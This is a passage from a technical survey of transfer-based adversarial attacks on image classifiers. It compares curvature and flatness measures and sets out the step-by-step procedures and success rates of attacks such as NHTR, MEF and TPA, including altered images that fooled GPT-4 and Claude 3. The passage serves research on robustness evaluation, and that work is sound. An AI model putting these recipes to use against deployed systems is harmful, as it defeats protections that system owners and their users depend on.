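A company that keeps its model on its own servers could object that robust accuracy is the wrong measure of its risk. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) similarly argue that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most real systems because owners guard their parameters closely. They also note that query limits can mostly stop query attacks. They consider transferred attacks the most realistic of the three because a transferred attack needs only one submission to the target.

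This objection is right about the company's immediate risk. If the company owns the first target above and its attackers switch to the new transferred attack, they fool it on ten images instead of two. It makes no difference to the company that a white-box attacker could have fooled it on 35. An attacker who can submit each image only once can't try several attacks to see which works, so the relevant figure is the accuracy under the strongest single attack. If the attacker can keep trying, it is appropriate to count only the images that the target still classifies correctly under every attack.

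Accuracy under transfer then measures the risk directly, but it depends on the attackers as well as the model. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The largest increase in average error across these targets was 4.61 points with undefended surrogates and 17.19 points with defended ones. An owner who relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk once attackers downloaded defended surrogates.

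The objection also depends on whether a defender can reasonably rely on keeping model weights secret. Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep some information secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can replace it easily and attackers cannot extract information about it through queries. Model weights meet neither condition well. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a new copy trained on the same data may well be vulnerable to the same transferred examples. Attackers can also learn about a model by querying it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a useful surrogate using only the labels that MetaMind's service returned.

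Athalye and colleagues are more willing to let the defender hide the weights, but they argue that a convincing test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes supplementing white-box tests with a similar "translucent-box" test, in which the attacker knows how the owner trained the model but not its weights. A company relying on secrecy should therefore want results for attacks built on surrogates trained the same way as its own model. It shouldn't be much reassured if attacks built on an unrelated, undefended surrogate rarely succeed.

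Some research on transfer is useful only for assessing this kind of risk. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) develops a stronger transferred attack against defences that had resisted transferred examples but weren't robust to white-box attacks. A higher success rate against such a defence adds little to what evaluators know about its robust accuracy, but it matters a great deal to anyone who was using the defence and counting on attackers not having the weights.

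True white-box robustness protects against transferred attacks, because a model that withstands every perturbation of an image within the budget also withstands the transferred ones. But models can rank differently under white-box and transferred attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested an ensemble that combines a robust model with an undefended one and ranked second against AutoAttack, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%. Several transferred attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy was no higher than 38.14%, probably because the attackers' undefended surrogates resembled the undefended model in the ensemble. A company that kept its weights secret and chose the ensemble for its leaderboard position would have been more exposed to those particular attacks than if it had chosen one of the adversarially trained models.

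## Three meanings of curvature

Papers on transfer often attribute better attacks to a loss that is "flat", "smooth" or of "low curvature". These words can describe a model's loss around the original image, the surrogate's loss around the adversarial example, or the loss as the model's weights change. A model can have low curvature in one sense and high curvature in another, so it matters which sense a paper measured and on which model.

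### How long a gradient stays accurate

An attacker's gradient $g = \nabla_x L$ is exact only at the image where the attacker computed it. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix $H$, the Hessian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the slope along pixel value $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ changes. For a small change $\delta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

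$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta, \qquad \nabla_x L(x+\delta) \approx g + H\delta$$

An attacker who relies on $g$ alone ignores the terms that contain $H$. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $H$, which is the strongest curvature in any direction. The attacker misjudges the loss by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda\|\delta\|^2$ and the gradient by at most $\Lambda\|\delta\|$. Doubling the step length can quadruple the error in the loss.

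Imagine an image with only two pixel values, where

$$g = (1, 0), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & h \\ h & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = (0.1, 0)$$

After this step, the gradient is $(1, 0.1h)$. It has turned by about 6 degrees if $h = 1$ and by about 63 degrees if $h = 20$. If the attacker keeps moving in the old direction, the loss rises at 99.5% of the steepest possible rate in the first case and at 45% in the second. The step raises the loss by 0.1 in both cases because $\delta^\top H\delta$ is zero, so the change in loss doesn't show how far the gradient has turned.

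Curvature can also change a gradient's length without turning it. If $h$ were in the top left corner of the matrix and the other entries were zero, the same step would give $(1 + 0.1h, 0)$. Real networks show both effects. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gradient of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average cosine of 0.43 with the direction of largest curvature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore moves partly in the direction where the gradient changes fastest.

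In the same experiments, at a budget of 4/255, the one-step gradient sign method left the network with 38.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD left it with 0.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the network further on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced its curvature. After this training, the two attacks left it with 61.0% and 56.9% accuracy, so one step was nearly as effective as twenty. The extra training changed more than the curvature, but the Taylor expansion predicts that lower curvature narrows the gap between the two attacks.

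A transferred attack depends on the Hessians of both the surrogate and the target. The surrogate's Hessian affects which $\delta$ the attacker finds, because it controls how the surrogate's gradient changes during the attack. This $\delta$ then changes the target's loss by about $g_t^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H_t\delta$, where $g_t$ and $H_t$ are the target's gradient and Hessian. If the two models have similar gradients at the original image, the first term is probably large, but we can't infer the second term from this similarity. Smoothing the surrogate doesn't change $H_t$.

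### Input curvature around clean images

Zhang and colleagues define a model's smoothness as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over clean images:

$$\sigma_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

"Smoothness" here refers to input curvature. The name is confusing because a larger value means a less smooth model. Each model has its own value, and the paper's theoretical bound on transfer includes both the surrogate's and the target's. The aim in the paper's experiments is to lower the surrogate's value.

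The choice of images affects the result, perhaps greatly. Zhang and colleagues propose estimating the average from training data, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 test images. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images.

They also point out that the size of a Hessian depends on the size of the gradient. If someone multiplies the loss by 10, the gradient and the Hessian both become 10 times as large, but the gradient turns no faster than before. Their remedy is to divide one by the other:

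$$C_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla_x^2 L\|_2}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2 + c}$$

The numerator is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the loss is roughly quadratic, a step of length $\|\delta\|$ changes the gradient by at most $\|\delta\|\,C_f(x)$ times its original length. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise of different sizes to images, the gradient's relative change followed this trend closely.

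The table gives some of their averages for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 test images.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 270.9 |
| Designed for low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 |

The network with a gradient penalty has a lower Hessian norm than the low-curvature network, but a higher normalised curvature. Adversarial training reduces the Hessian norm by a factor of 12 and the normalised curvature by a factor of about 4, so a good part of the apparent smoothing comes from smaller gradients. Zhang and colleagues report only the largest eigenvalue, so their results can't separate the effect of smaller gradients from that of lower normalised curvature.

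### Flat maxima at the adversarial example

Attackers can also look for flatness at the altered image, without retraining the surrogate. Long, Tian and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, describe a flat maximum as a whole neighbourhood with both high loss and low curvature. The loss in question is the surrogate's. Their attack looks for an adversarial example $x_{\text{adv}}$ within the budget that maximises

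$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \in B(x_{\text{adv}},\,\xi)}\Big[L_s(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 L_s(x')\Big]$$

Here $L_s$ is the surrogate's loss, $\xi$ is the radius of the neighbourhood, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to flatness. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

The method tries to reduce curvature by adding the trace. A loss curves downwards at a peak, so the trace there is negative, and a sharper peak makes it more negative. Subtracting the trace would therefore reward sharp peaks. Long and colleagues prove that the trace is negative at and near a local maximum, and report that it was consistently negative in their experiments. The proof may not cover every adversarial example, because an attack often stops at the edge of the perturbation budget while the loss is still rising, and the trace can be positive there.

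Some papers confuse changes to the image with changes to the model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) defines flat maxima as regions where small changes in the model's parameters barely change the loss. It gives two attacks, RAP and PGN, as examples, but both control how the loss changes around the altered image and leave the surrogate's parameters unchanged. The definition still has some intuitive appeal, since the target is a model with different parameters.

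### Weight sharpness and SAM

Weight sharpness is the largest rise in a model's average training loss when its weights $\theta$ move by at most a distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta + u) - L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

The images stay the same. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed training models to keep both this rise and the ordinary loss low. Adding the two gives the SAM objective:

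$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta + u)$$

(They also add a standard penalty on large weights.) The objective has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but the inner maximization changes the weights and not the pixels. Finding the exact maximum would be too expensive, so SAM treats the loss as linear within the distance $\rho$. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

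1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

In symbols, the gradient used in the update is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\|_2}\right)$$

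This needs two gradient computations per update, while ordinary training needs one. It also drops some second-derivative terms. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues got worse results when they included those terms.

SAM was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary unseen images, not robustness. On CIFAR-10, for example, it cut a WideResNet's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. In work on transfer, the model trained with SAM is usually the surrogate, but the owner of a target model could also train with SAM.

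Research on adversarial training uses "flat" in another sense. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) changes the weights, as SAM does, but measures the loss on adversarial examples generated with PGD. A model is flat in this sense if its loss on attacked images barely changes when its weights change slightly. This is different from how quickly its input gradient changes as the input changes.

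### Estimating curvature without the full Hessian

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Researchers avoid computing them all by multiplying the Hessian by one vector at a time. For a vector $v$ and a small distance $\tau$,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + \tau v) - \nabla_x L(x)}{\tau}$$

This takes only two gradient computations. Automatic differentiation can also give the product exactly without building the matrix.

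Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue by starting with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplying it by $H$ and rescaling the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of strongest curvature, so the vector usually settles on the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of $H$ by averaging $v^\top Hv$ over random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The terms from the off-diagonal entries of $H$ cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries, the trace.

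The trace can be zero even when the curvature is large, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. In the two-pixel example, $v^\top Hv$ equals $2hv_1v_2$, which averages to zero for any $h$. With $h = 20$ the eigenvalues are 20 and −20, so the trace is zero even though the gradient turned by 63 degrees. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this cancellation by starting from the average squared length of $Hv$, which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues (800 in the example). At a true maximum no eigenvalue is positive, so they can't cancel and the trace is a more sensible measure.

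Long and colleagues don't use the full trace in their final attack. They estimate $v^\top Hv$ from three values of the loss,

$$v^\top Hv \approx \frac{L(x+\tau v) + L(x-\tau v) - 2L(x)}{\tau^2}$$

and replace the random vectors with the direction of the gradient. This measures curvature along one line. In the two-pixel example, it gives zero however large $h$ is. Their attack repeats the estimate at 20 random points per step, each with its own gradient, so it does cover several directions. But their claim that the method penalises curvature in all directions is too strong.

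The distance $\tau$ matters as well. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which makes the class scores piecewise linear in the pixels. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the scores bend only at the kinks between linear pieces. A tiny $\tau$ usually misses the kinks, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a larger $\tau$ to measure how the gradient varies over the kind of distance an attack covers.

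### When confidence looks like flatness

A very confident model can appear smooth because its loss barely changes with the input. Suppose a two-class model computes a margin $m = w^\top x$, the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. Its cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian is $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong class.

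Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves the model's prediction on every image unchanged, so its robust accuracy does not change either. For an image whose margin was 0.5, the margin rises to 10, the input curvature falls to about a thirteenth of its old value, and the normalised curvature becomes 32 times as high. Neither change in curvature reflects a change in the gradient's direction, which is the same everywhere because the scores are linear.

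If the multiplier is large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, as happened with the ballot-mark classifiers. Both measures of curvature would then be zero, so the model would look perfectly smooth. Srinivas and colleagues describe a less extreme form of gradient masking, in which the gradient is small at the original image but grows quickly nearby. Normalised curvature can detect this if the gradient isn't exactly zero.

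The same formula gives equally low curvature when the model is confidently wrong, with a margin of −10. The loss is then about 10, compared with 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so the definition of a flat maximum has to require high loss as well as low curvature. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. Low curvature at an adversarial example may therefore mean only that the surrogate is confidently wrong, and the target may not make the same mistake.

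### Flat in weights, curved in inputs

Weight sharpness and input curvature can differ greatly even in a model with one weight $w$ and one input $x$. Let the loss be $\psi(wx)$, where $\psi$ is a curved function. Its second derivative is $x^2\psi''$ with respect to the weight and $w^2\psi''$ with respect to the input. If $x = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, the loss curves 10,000 times as strongly in the input as in the weight.

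Walter and colleagues measured flatness in the weights of a network's penultimate layer and proved that it implies robustness only close to the data. They found that for a model to stay robust further away, its loss has to curve sharply away from the region where ordinary images lie.

Zhang and colleagues measured the input curvature of surrogates trained in different ways. SAM and a penalty on the weight gradient generally lowered it, but penalties on the input gradient lowered it much further, especially on CIFAR-10. The researchers describe the effect of weight penalties on input curvature as marginal and unstable, so SAM probably produces better surrogates for other reasons too.

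## Attacks that seek flat regions of the surrogate's loss

An ordinary attack changes an image over a fixed number of steps to increase the surrogate's loss. If it ends on a narrow peak, a target with a slightly different loss may still classify the image correctly. Several recent attacks therefore look for a flat maximum, where the surrogate's loss stays high for nearby images too.

### Why a flat maximum might transfer

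The idea comes from SAM, which looks for weights around which a model's loss is flat. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the intuition that the loss on test data looks like a slightly shifted version of the loss on training data. In a transferred attack, the surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the test data.

Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak, where it equals $10 - 2d^2$ at distance $d$ from the top, and a broad one, where it equals $7 - 0.1d^2$. The target's loss has the same shape but is shifted two units to one side. An attacker who stops at the top of the surrogate's narrow peak gets a loss of 10 on the surrogate and 2 on the target. At the top of the broad peak, the loss is 7 on the surrogate and 6.6 on the target, so choosing the broad peak lowers the surrogate's loss by 3 but raises the target's by 4.6.

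This works because the surrogate's loss and the target's loss differ only by a small shift. A broad peak on the surrogate doesn't help if the target has no peak in that area.

### RAP and PGN

Zeyu Qin and colleagues built reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) on this idea in 2022. At each step, RAP searches near the current adversarial example for the image with the lowest surrogate loss, then changes the example to raise the loss there. With a search radius of two units, the lowest loss it would find is 2 near the narrow peak above and 6.6 near the broad one. The search takes a lot of computation, and Long and colleagues count eight gradient computations per step.

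Zhijin Ge and colleagues introduced Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN) in 2023. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) write PGN's objective as the loss at the adversarial example minus a multiple of the steepest slope nearby. PGN has to use nearby slopes because the slope at the top of a smooth peak is zero, however narrow the peak is. In the example, the slope two units from the top is 8 on the narrow peak and 0.4 on the broad one, so PGN's objective is higher at the broad peak if the slope is multiplied by more than about 0.4.

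### Negative Hessian Trace Regularization

RAP works with the loss and PGN with its slope, but Long and colleagues wanted to control curvature directly. Their first objective subtracted the largest Hessian trace in the neighbourhood from the average loss. Finding the largest trace is intractable, so they replaced it with the average trace over random points. They then added this average instead of subtracting it, because the trace is negative near a smooth peak, as in the example, where the second derivatives are −4 and −0.2.

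The proof that the trace is negative assumes that the loss has second derivatives everywhere. Three of the four surrogates in the main experiments break this assumption because they use ReLU activations, which create kinks in the loss where second derivatives don't exist. Between kinks, the class scores are linear in the pixels, and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the scores. The trace of the Hessian therefore can't be negative there, and the loss can bend downwards only at the kinks. The negative values that Long and colleagues measured on Inception-v3 presumably come from comparing losses over a distance long enough to cross kinks.

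The attack itself uses such distances, so it doesn't depend on the proof. It replaces the trace with the estimate from three loss values described earlier, taken along the normalised gradient $v$. If we absorb the factor $1/h^2$ into the weight $\lambda$ and write $\beta = 1 - 2\lambda$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\beta L_s(x') + \tfrac{1-\beta}{2}\big(L_s(x'+hv) + L_s(x'-hv)\big)\Big]$$

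Here $x'$ is a random point near the adversarial example and $h$ sets the distance between the three points. The expression is now a weighted average of three losses and no longer contains the Hessian. Long and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.3$, which gives the middle point a weight of 30% and the other two 35% each. With the outer points two units from the top, the narrow peak scores 4.4 and the broad one 6.7.

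The attack has a budget of 16/255 and takes ten steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random points around the current adversarial example, changing each pixel value by up to 48/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at each point.
3. Move a short distance forwards and backwards along that gradient, and compute the gradient at both places.
4. Combine the three gradients with the weights above, then average over the 20 points.
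5. Rescale the result and add it to the running total from earlier steps (momentum).
6. Move every pixel value by 1.6/255 in the direction of the total's sign, and clip the image to the budget.

The random points can lie up to 64/255 from the original image, four times the budget, but the finished example stays within the budget. The attack uses 600 gradients, compared with ten for MI-FGSM, the basic momentum attack it builds on.

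This extra computation matters because Li and colleagues found in TA-Bench that averaging gradients over altered images accounts for much of the improvement in many attacks. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would remove the trace term and leave plain averaging over random points. Long and colleagues plot results for $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9, with the best transfer at 0.3, so the outer points seem to help. But a fair control would use $\beta = 1$ and three times as many random points, so that both attacks compute 600 gradients. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from penalising curvature and how much from extra averaging.

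### What NHTR achieved against each kind of target

Long and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images and counted every misclassification by the target as a success. The table averages their results separately for undefended convolutional targets (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and undefended transformers (Swin-B and DeiT-B).

| Surrogate | Undefended targets | MI-FGSM | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
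|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 42.3% | 69.8% | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Transformers | 14.6% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B | Convolutional | 34.4% | 50.8% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B | Transformers | 51.7% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 80.7% |

NHTR's success rate is five or six points higher than PGN's in every row, and about nine or ten points higher with a ResNet-101 surrogate. The improvement is about as large on transformers as on convolutional networks, so the gap between the two families hardly changes. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, both attacks succeed 38 points more often on convolutional networks than on transformers.

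The ANDA attack models a distribution of possible perturbations and doesn't explicitly look for flatness. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it averaged 63.6% on the five targets, compared with 64.1% for PGN. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, ANDA averaged 71.4% and PGN 69.3%. Evidently an attack can transfer well without being designed to find flat maxima, although ANDA's examples may happen to be flat.

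The defended targets include three Inception-type networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on several models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, NHTR fooled these networks on an average of 63.9% of images, PGN on 58.9%, and VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, on 36.1%. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model before classifying them, and with a budget of 4/255, NHTR fooled the target on 11.3% of images and PGN on 7.1%.

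With a stronger surrogate, made by averaging the scores of three networks, NHTR reached 90.5% on the undefended targets and 86.3% on four adversarially trained ones. But an attack that does better on undefended targets doesn't always do better on adversarially trained ones. RAP was slightly ahead of VMI-FGSM on the undefended targets (73.1% against 72.6%) but far behind on the adversarially trained ones (28.0% against 49.1%).

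Some of the RAP figures look unreliable. Long and colleagues report that RAP fooled one adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 54.3% of images when it used a single surrogate, but on 27.4% when it used the three surrogates combined. They also list the same two success rates, 54.3% and 48.4%, for each of their two single surrogates. Qiu and colleagues ran RAP from Inception-v3 against what appears to be the same target and measured 16.3%.

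### Maximin Expected Flatness

Qiu and colleagues divide flatness attacks into those that optimise the worst point in a neighbourhood, such as RAP and PGN, and those that optimise an average over it. They ran four attacks for 100 steps and measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps. After the success rate settled, the similarity averaged 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, compared with 0.38 and 0.88 for two averaging attacks. They conclude that worst-point attacks keep jumping between peaks, while averaging attacks settle too early on a mediocre plateau.

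Their own attack, Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), combines the two:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;\min_{x_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L_s(x')\big]$$

MEF averages the loss over points within 2.4/255 of the centre $x_c$, which can lie up to 32/255 from the adversarial example. It looks for the small region nearby where this average is lowest and raises the average there. To save time, MEF chooses each region using gradients from the previous step, so it needs only one new gradient per random point, while PGN needs two.

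The table shows averages of Qiu and colleagues' results from a ResNet-50 surrogate with a perturbation limit of 16/255. FEM maximises only the average loss over random nearby points. TPA is Fan and colleagues' attack, described below.

| Attack | Seven undefended convolutional targets | Three undefended transformers | Four adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 62.9% | 22.1% | 16.2% |
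| TPA | 69.9% | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| RAP | 77.3% | 29.5% | 18.1% |
| PGN | 89.8% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| FEM | 91.2% | 45.4% | 44.3% |
| MEF, half PGN's cost | 92.8% | 53.7% | 60.2% |
| MEF, same cost as PGN | 96.3% | 58.0% | 64.2% |

MEF leads in all three columns, but the ranking of the other attacks varies. RAP scores 14 points higher than MI-FGSM on undefended convolutional networks but only two points higher on adversarially trained ones. FEM beats PGN on the undefended convolutional targets but trails it by 12 points on the adversarially trained ones. Against undefended convolutional networks, FEM also comes within two points of the version of MEF that uses less compute, which suggests that simple averaging can work almost as well there.

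These are all results at a generous budget. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' independent comparison, MEF lost most of its success at 4/255.

### Fan and colleagues' bound

Fan and colleagues challenge the belief that flat adversarial examples necessarily transfer better. They study the difference between the two models' losses, $D(x) = L_t(x) - L_s(x)$, where $L_t$ is the target's loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$, they bound its average square by

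$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,D(x+\delta)^2 \;\le\;& \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big] \\ &+ (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla L_s(x+\delta)\|^2\big] \\ &+ 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\partial_i^2 L_s(x+\delta)\big|\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The constant $C$ is at most 1. The top line measures how much the models' losses and gradients differ on the original images. The middle line contains the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example. The bottom line contains the curvature of that loss, measured by the sum of the absolute second derivatives along each pixel value.

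Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to mean a small slope at the example, so they argue that flatness alone can't make the bound small. They illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$, which has peaks of equal height at $x \approx 1.25$ and $x \approx 2.80$. The slope is zero at both, but the second derivative is about −6.3 at the first and −31.4 at the second, so a method that checks only the slope can't distinguish the peaks.

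But this is an argument for looking at curvature, and Long and colleagues already include low curvature in their definition of a flat maximum. Under that definition, both the slope and the curvature terms measure flatness. The definition doesn't cover the difference between the models on the original images, which the attacker can change only by choosing another surrogate. If this difference is large, even a very flat example may fail on the target.

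The bound therefore gives reason to doubt only the claim that flatness is sufficient. Two of its three terms suggest that flatness is useful. The bound doesn't show that flatness is necessary, because it is an upper limit, and the difference between the losses may be small even when the limit is large.

The proof also has problems. Fan and colleagues assume that an altered image is no more probable in nature than the original, but one step uses an inequality that implies it is more probable. They then claim that the bound guarantees a minimum target loss, $L_t^2 \ge |L_s^2 - K|$, where $K$ is the bound's right-hand side. For a surrogate loss of 2 and a $K$ of 100, the target loss would have to be at least 9.8, although they assume that it never exceeds the surrogate's. A valid version is $L_t \ge L_s - |D|$, so a small difference between the models helps only if the surrogate's loss is high.

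Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, itself seeks flat regions. It maximises the surrogate's loss minus a multiple of the average gradient norm at random points nearby. When that norm is small throughout a neighbourhood, the gradient can't change much across it, so the attack limits curvature as well as slope. Fan and colleagues report very high success rates, but when Qiu and colleagues ran TPA with the same surrogate (ResNet-50) and budget (16/255), they got much lower ones.

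| Target | MI-FGSM, Fan | MI-FGSM, Qiu | TPA, Fan | TPA, Qiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 68.6% | 50.5% | 98.7% | 60.5% |
| Vision transformer | 43.1% | 20.2% | 93.5% | 23.6% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 43.2% | 9.4% | 72.8% | 9.3% |

The two groups used different images and perhaps different versions of the models, which could explain why even MI-FGSM scored higher in Fan and colleagues' tests. The discrepancy for TPA is much larger. The difference in the number of steps (20 versus 10) is unlikely to explain it, since Fan and colleagues found that the number of steps had almost no effect. Neither group was neutral, because each was promoting its own attack.

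### Does the flatter example transfer better?

Qiu and colleagues reply to Fan and colleagues with their own bound. For each order of derivative $n$, the bound adds three quantities: how much the surrogate's derivatives vary near an image, how much the target's vary, and how far the two models' derivatives differ on average. It then multiplies each sum by $\|\delta\|^n/n!$. Qiu and colleagues conclude that making the surrogate's loss flatter is necessary and sufficient for better transfer in practice, and that variation in the loss itself ($n = 0$) matters most.

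Neither conclusion follows. The theorem concerns flatness around the original image, where an attack can't change the surrogate's loss. Setting $\delta$ to zero lets us apply it at the adversarial example instead, but the bound then contains the average difference between the two models' losses around that example, which is nearly the quantity it was supposed to bound. The higher-derivative terms may not be negligible either. A perturbation that changes every value of a 299 by 299 pixel colour image by 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 32, and $32^n/n!$ keeps growing until $n$ reaches about 31.

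The measurements are more useful than the theorems. Long and colleagues estimated the average negative trace at examples built on Inception-v3 as 12.5 for RAP, 9.3 for PGN and 5.2 for NHTR. Success rates rise from RAP to PGN to NHTR, as the flatness claim predicts, but the comparison covers only three attacks on one surrogate.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much the surrogate's loss changes on average within 32/255 of an adversarial example. On Inception-v3, the change was 1.24 for TPA and 2.11 for PGN, so TPA's examples were flatter. In the same tests, TPA fooled the undefended convolutional targets on 59.7% of images and PGN on 85.5%. TPA's examples were also flatter than PGN's on both ResNets, and again transferred less often. Qiu and colleagues see a strong correlation between flatness and transfer in their data, and MEF has the flattest examples and the best transfer. But the comparison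 of TPA with PGN supports Fan and colleagues' main claim, even though TPA, their own attack, transferred less often.

A likely explanation is that TPA found flat regions where the surrogate's loss was too low. Fan and colleagues themselves found that penalizing the gradient too heavily weakens TPA, because it then finds flat regions where the adversarial examples do little harm even to the surrogate. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* likewise warns that an attack must find a maximum that is high as well as flat.

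Later attacks also seek flat regions, but in different ways. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) criticises earlier methods for relying too much on flatness at single points and proposes another way to reach flat maxima. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attributes its attack's better transfer to flatter maxima, based partly on loss surfaces around four images. A more direct test would compare adversarial examples that have equal surrogate loss, use the same number of gradient computations, and differ only in flatness. None of these comparisons does this, so although flatness may well help, we don't know by how much.

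### What these papers measured on the targets

Long, Fan, Qiu and their colleagues all report how often the target models misclassify transferred examples. None compares those rates with the rates from a white-box attack on the same models or reports robust accuracy.

Some of the defended models that Fan and colleagues tested also misclassify many images even when the attack is weak. Against a model adversarially trained with a large $\ell_2$ budget, they report a success rate of 87.2% for TPA and 74.1% for the weakest attack they tested. Mistakes the model would make without any attack probably account for part of both figures. They also submitted 100 altered images to commercial systems and asked one volunteer to rate the answers. According to these ratings, GPT-4 failed on 56% of the images and Claude 3 on 62%, but they report no ratings for the unaltered photographs.

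NHTR fooled one adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 70.8% of images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. If that rate covers all 1,000 images, the model's robust accuracy on them at this budget is at most 29.2%, while PGN's result gave an upper bound of 34.6%. A white-box attack might already have given a tighter upper bound than either.

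## How much the difference in architecture matters

NHTR fooled undefended convolutional networks far more often than undefended transformers when its surrogate was Inception-v3, a convolutional network. Gaps like this are common, and papers often present a higher success rate on the family the surrogate doesn't belong to as a sign that their attack overcomes the difference in architecture. But a surrogate and a target usually differ in more than architecture. Their random seeds, training methods or training data may also differ, and each of these differences can reduce transfer.

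### Why the gradients might differ

An attacker computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every layer to the pixels, so the gradient depends on the design of the layers. Imagine a row of four pixels and two linear models. The surrogate has weights (1, −1, 1, −1), so it responds to contrast between neighbouring pixels. The target has weights (3, 1, 3, 1) and responds mostly to overall brightness. The best attack on the surrogate changes the pixels by $+\varepsilon, -\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, -\varepsilon$ and raises the target's score by $4\varepsilon$, half as much as a white-box attack on the target would. If the target's weights were all equal, the same attack wouldn't change its score.

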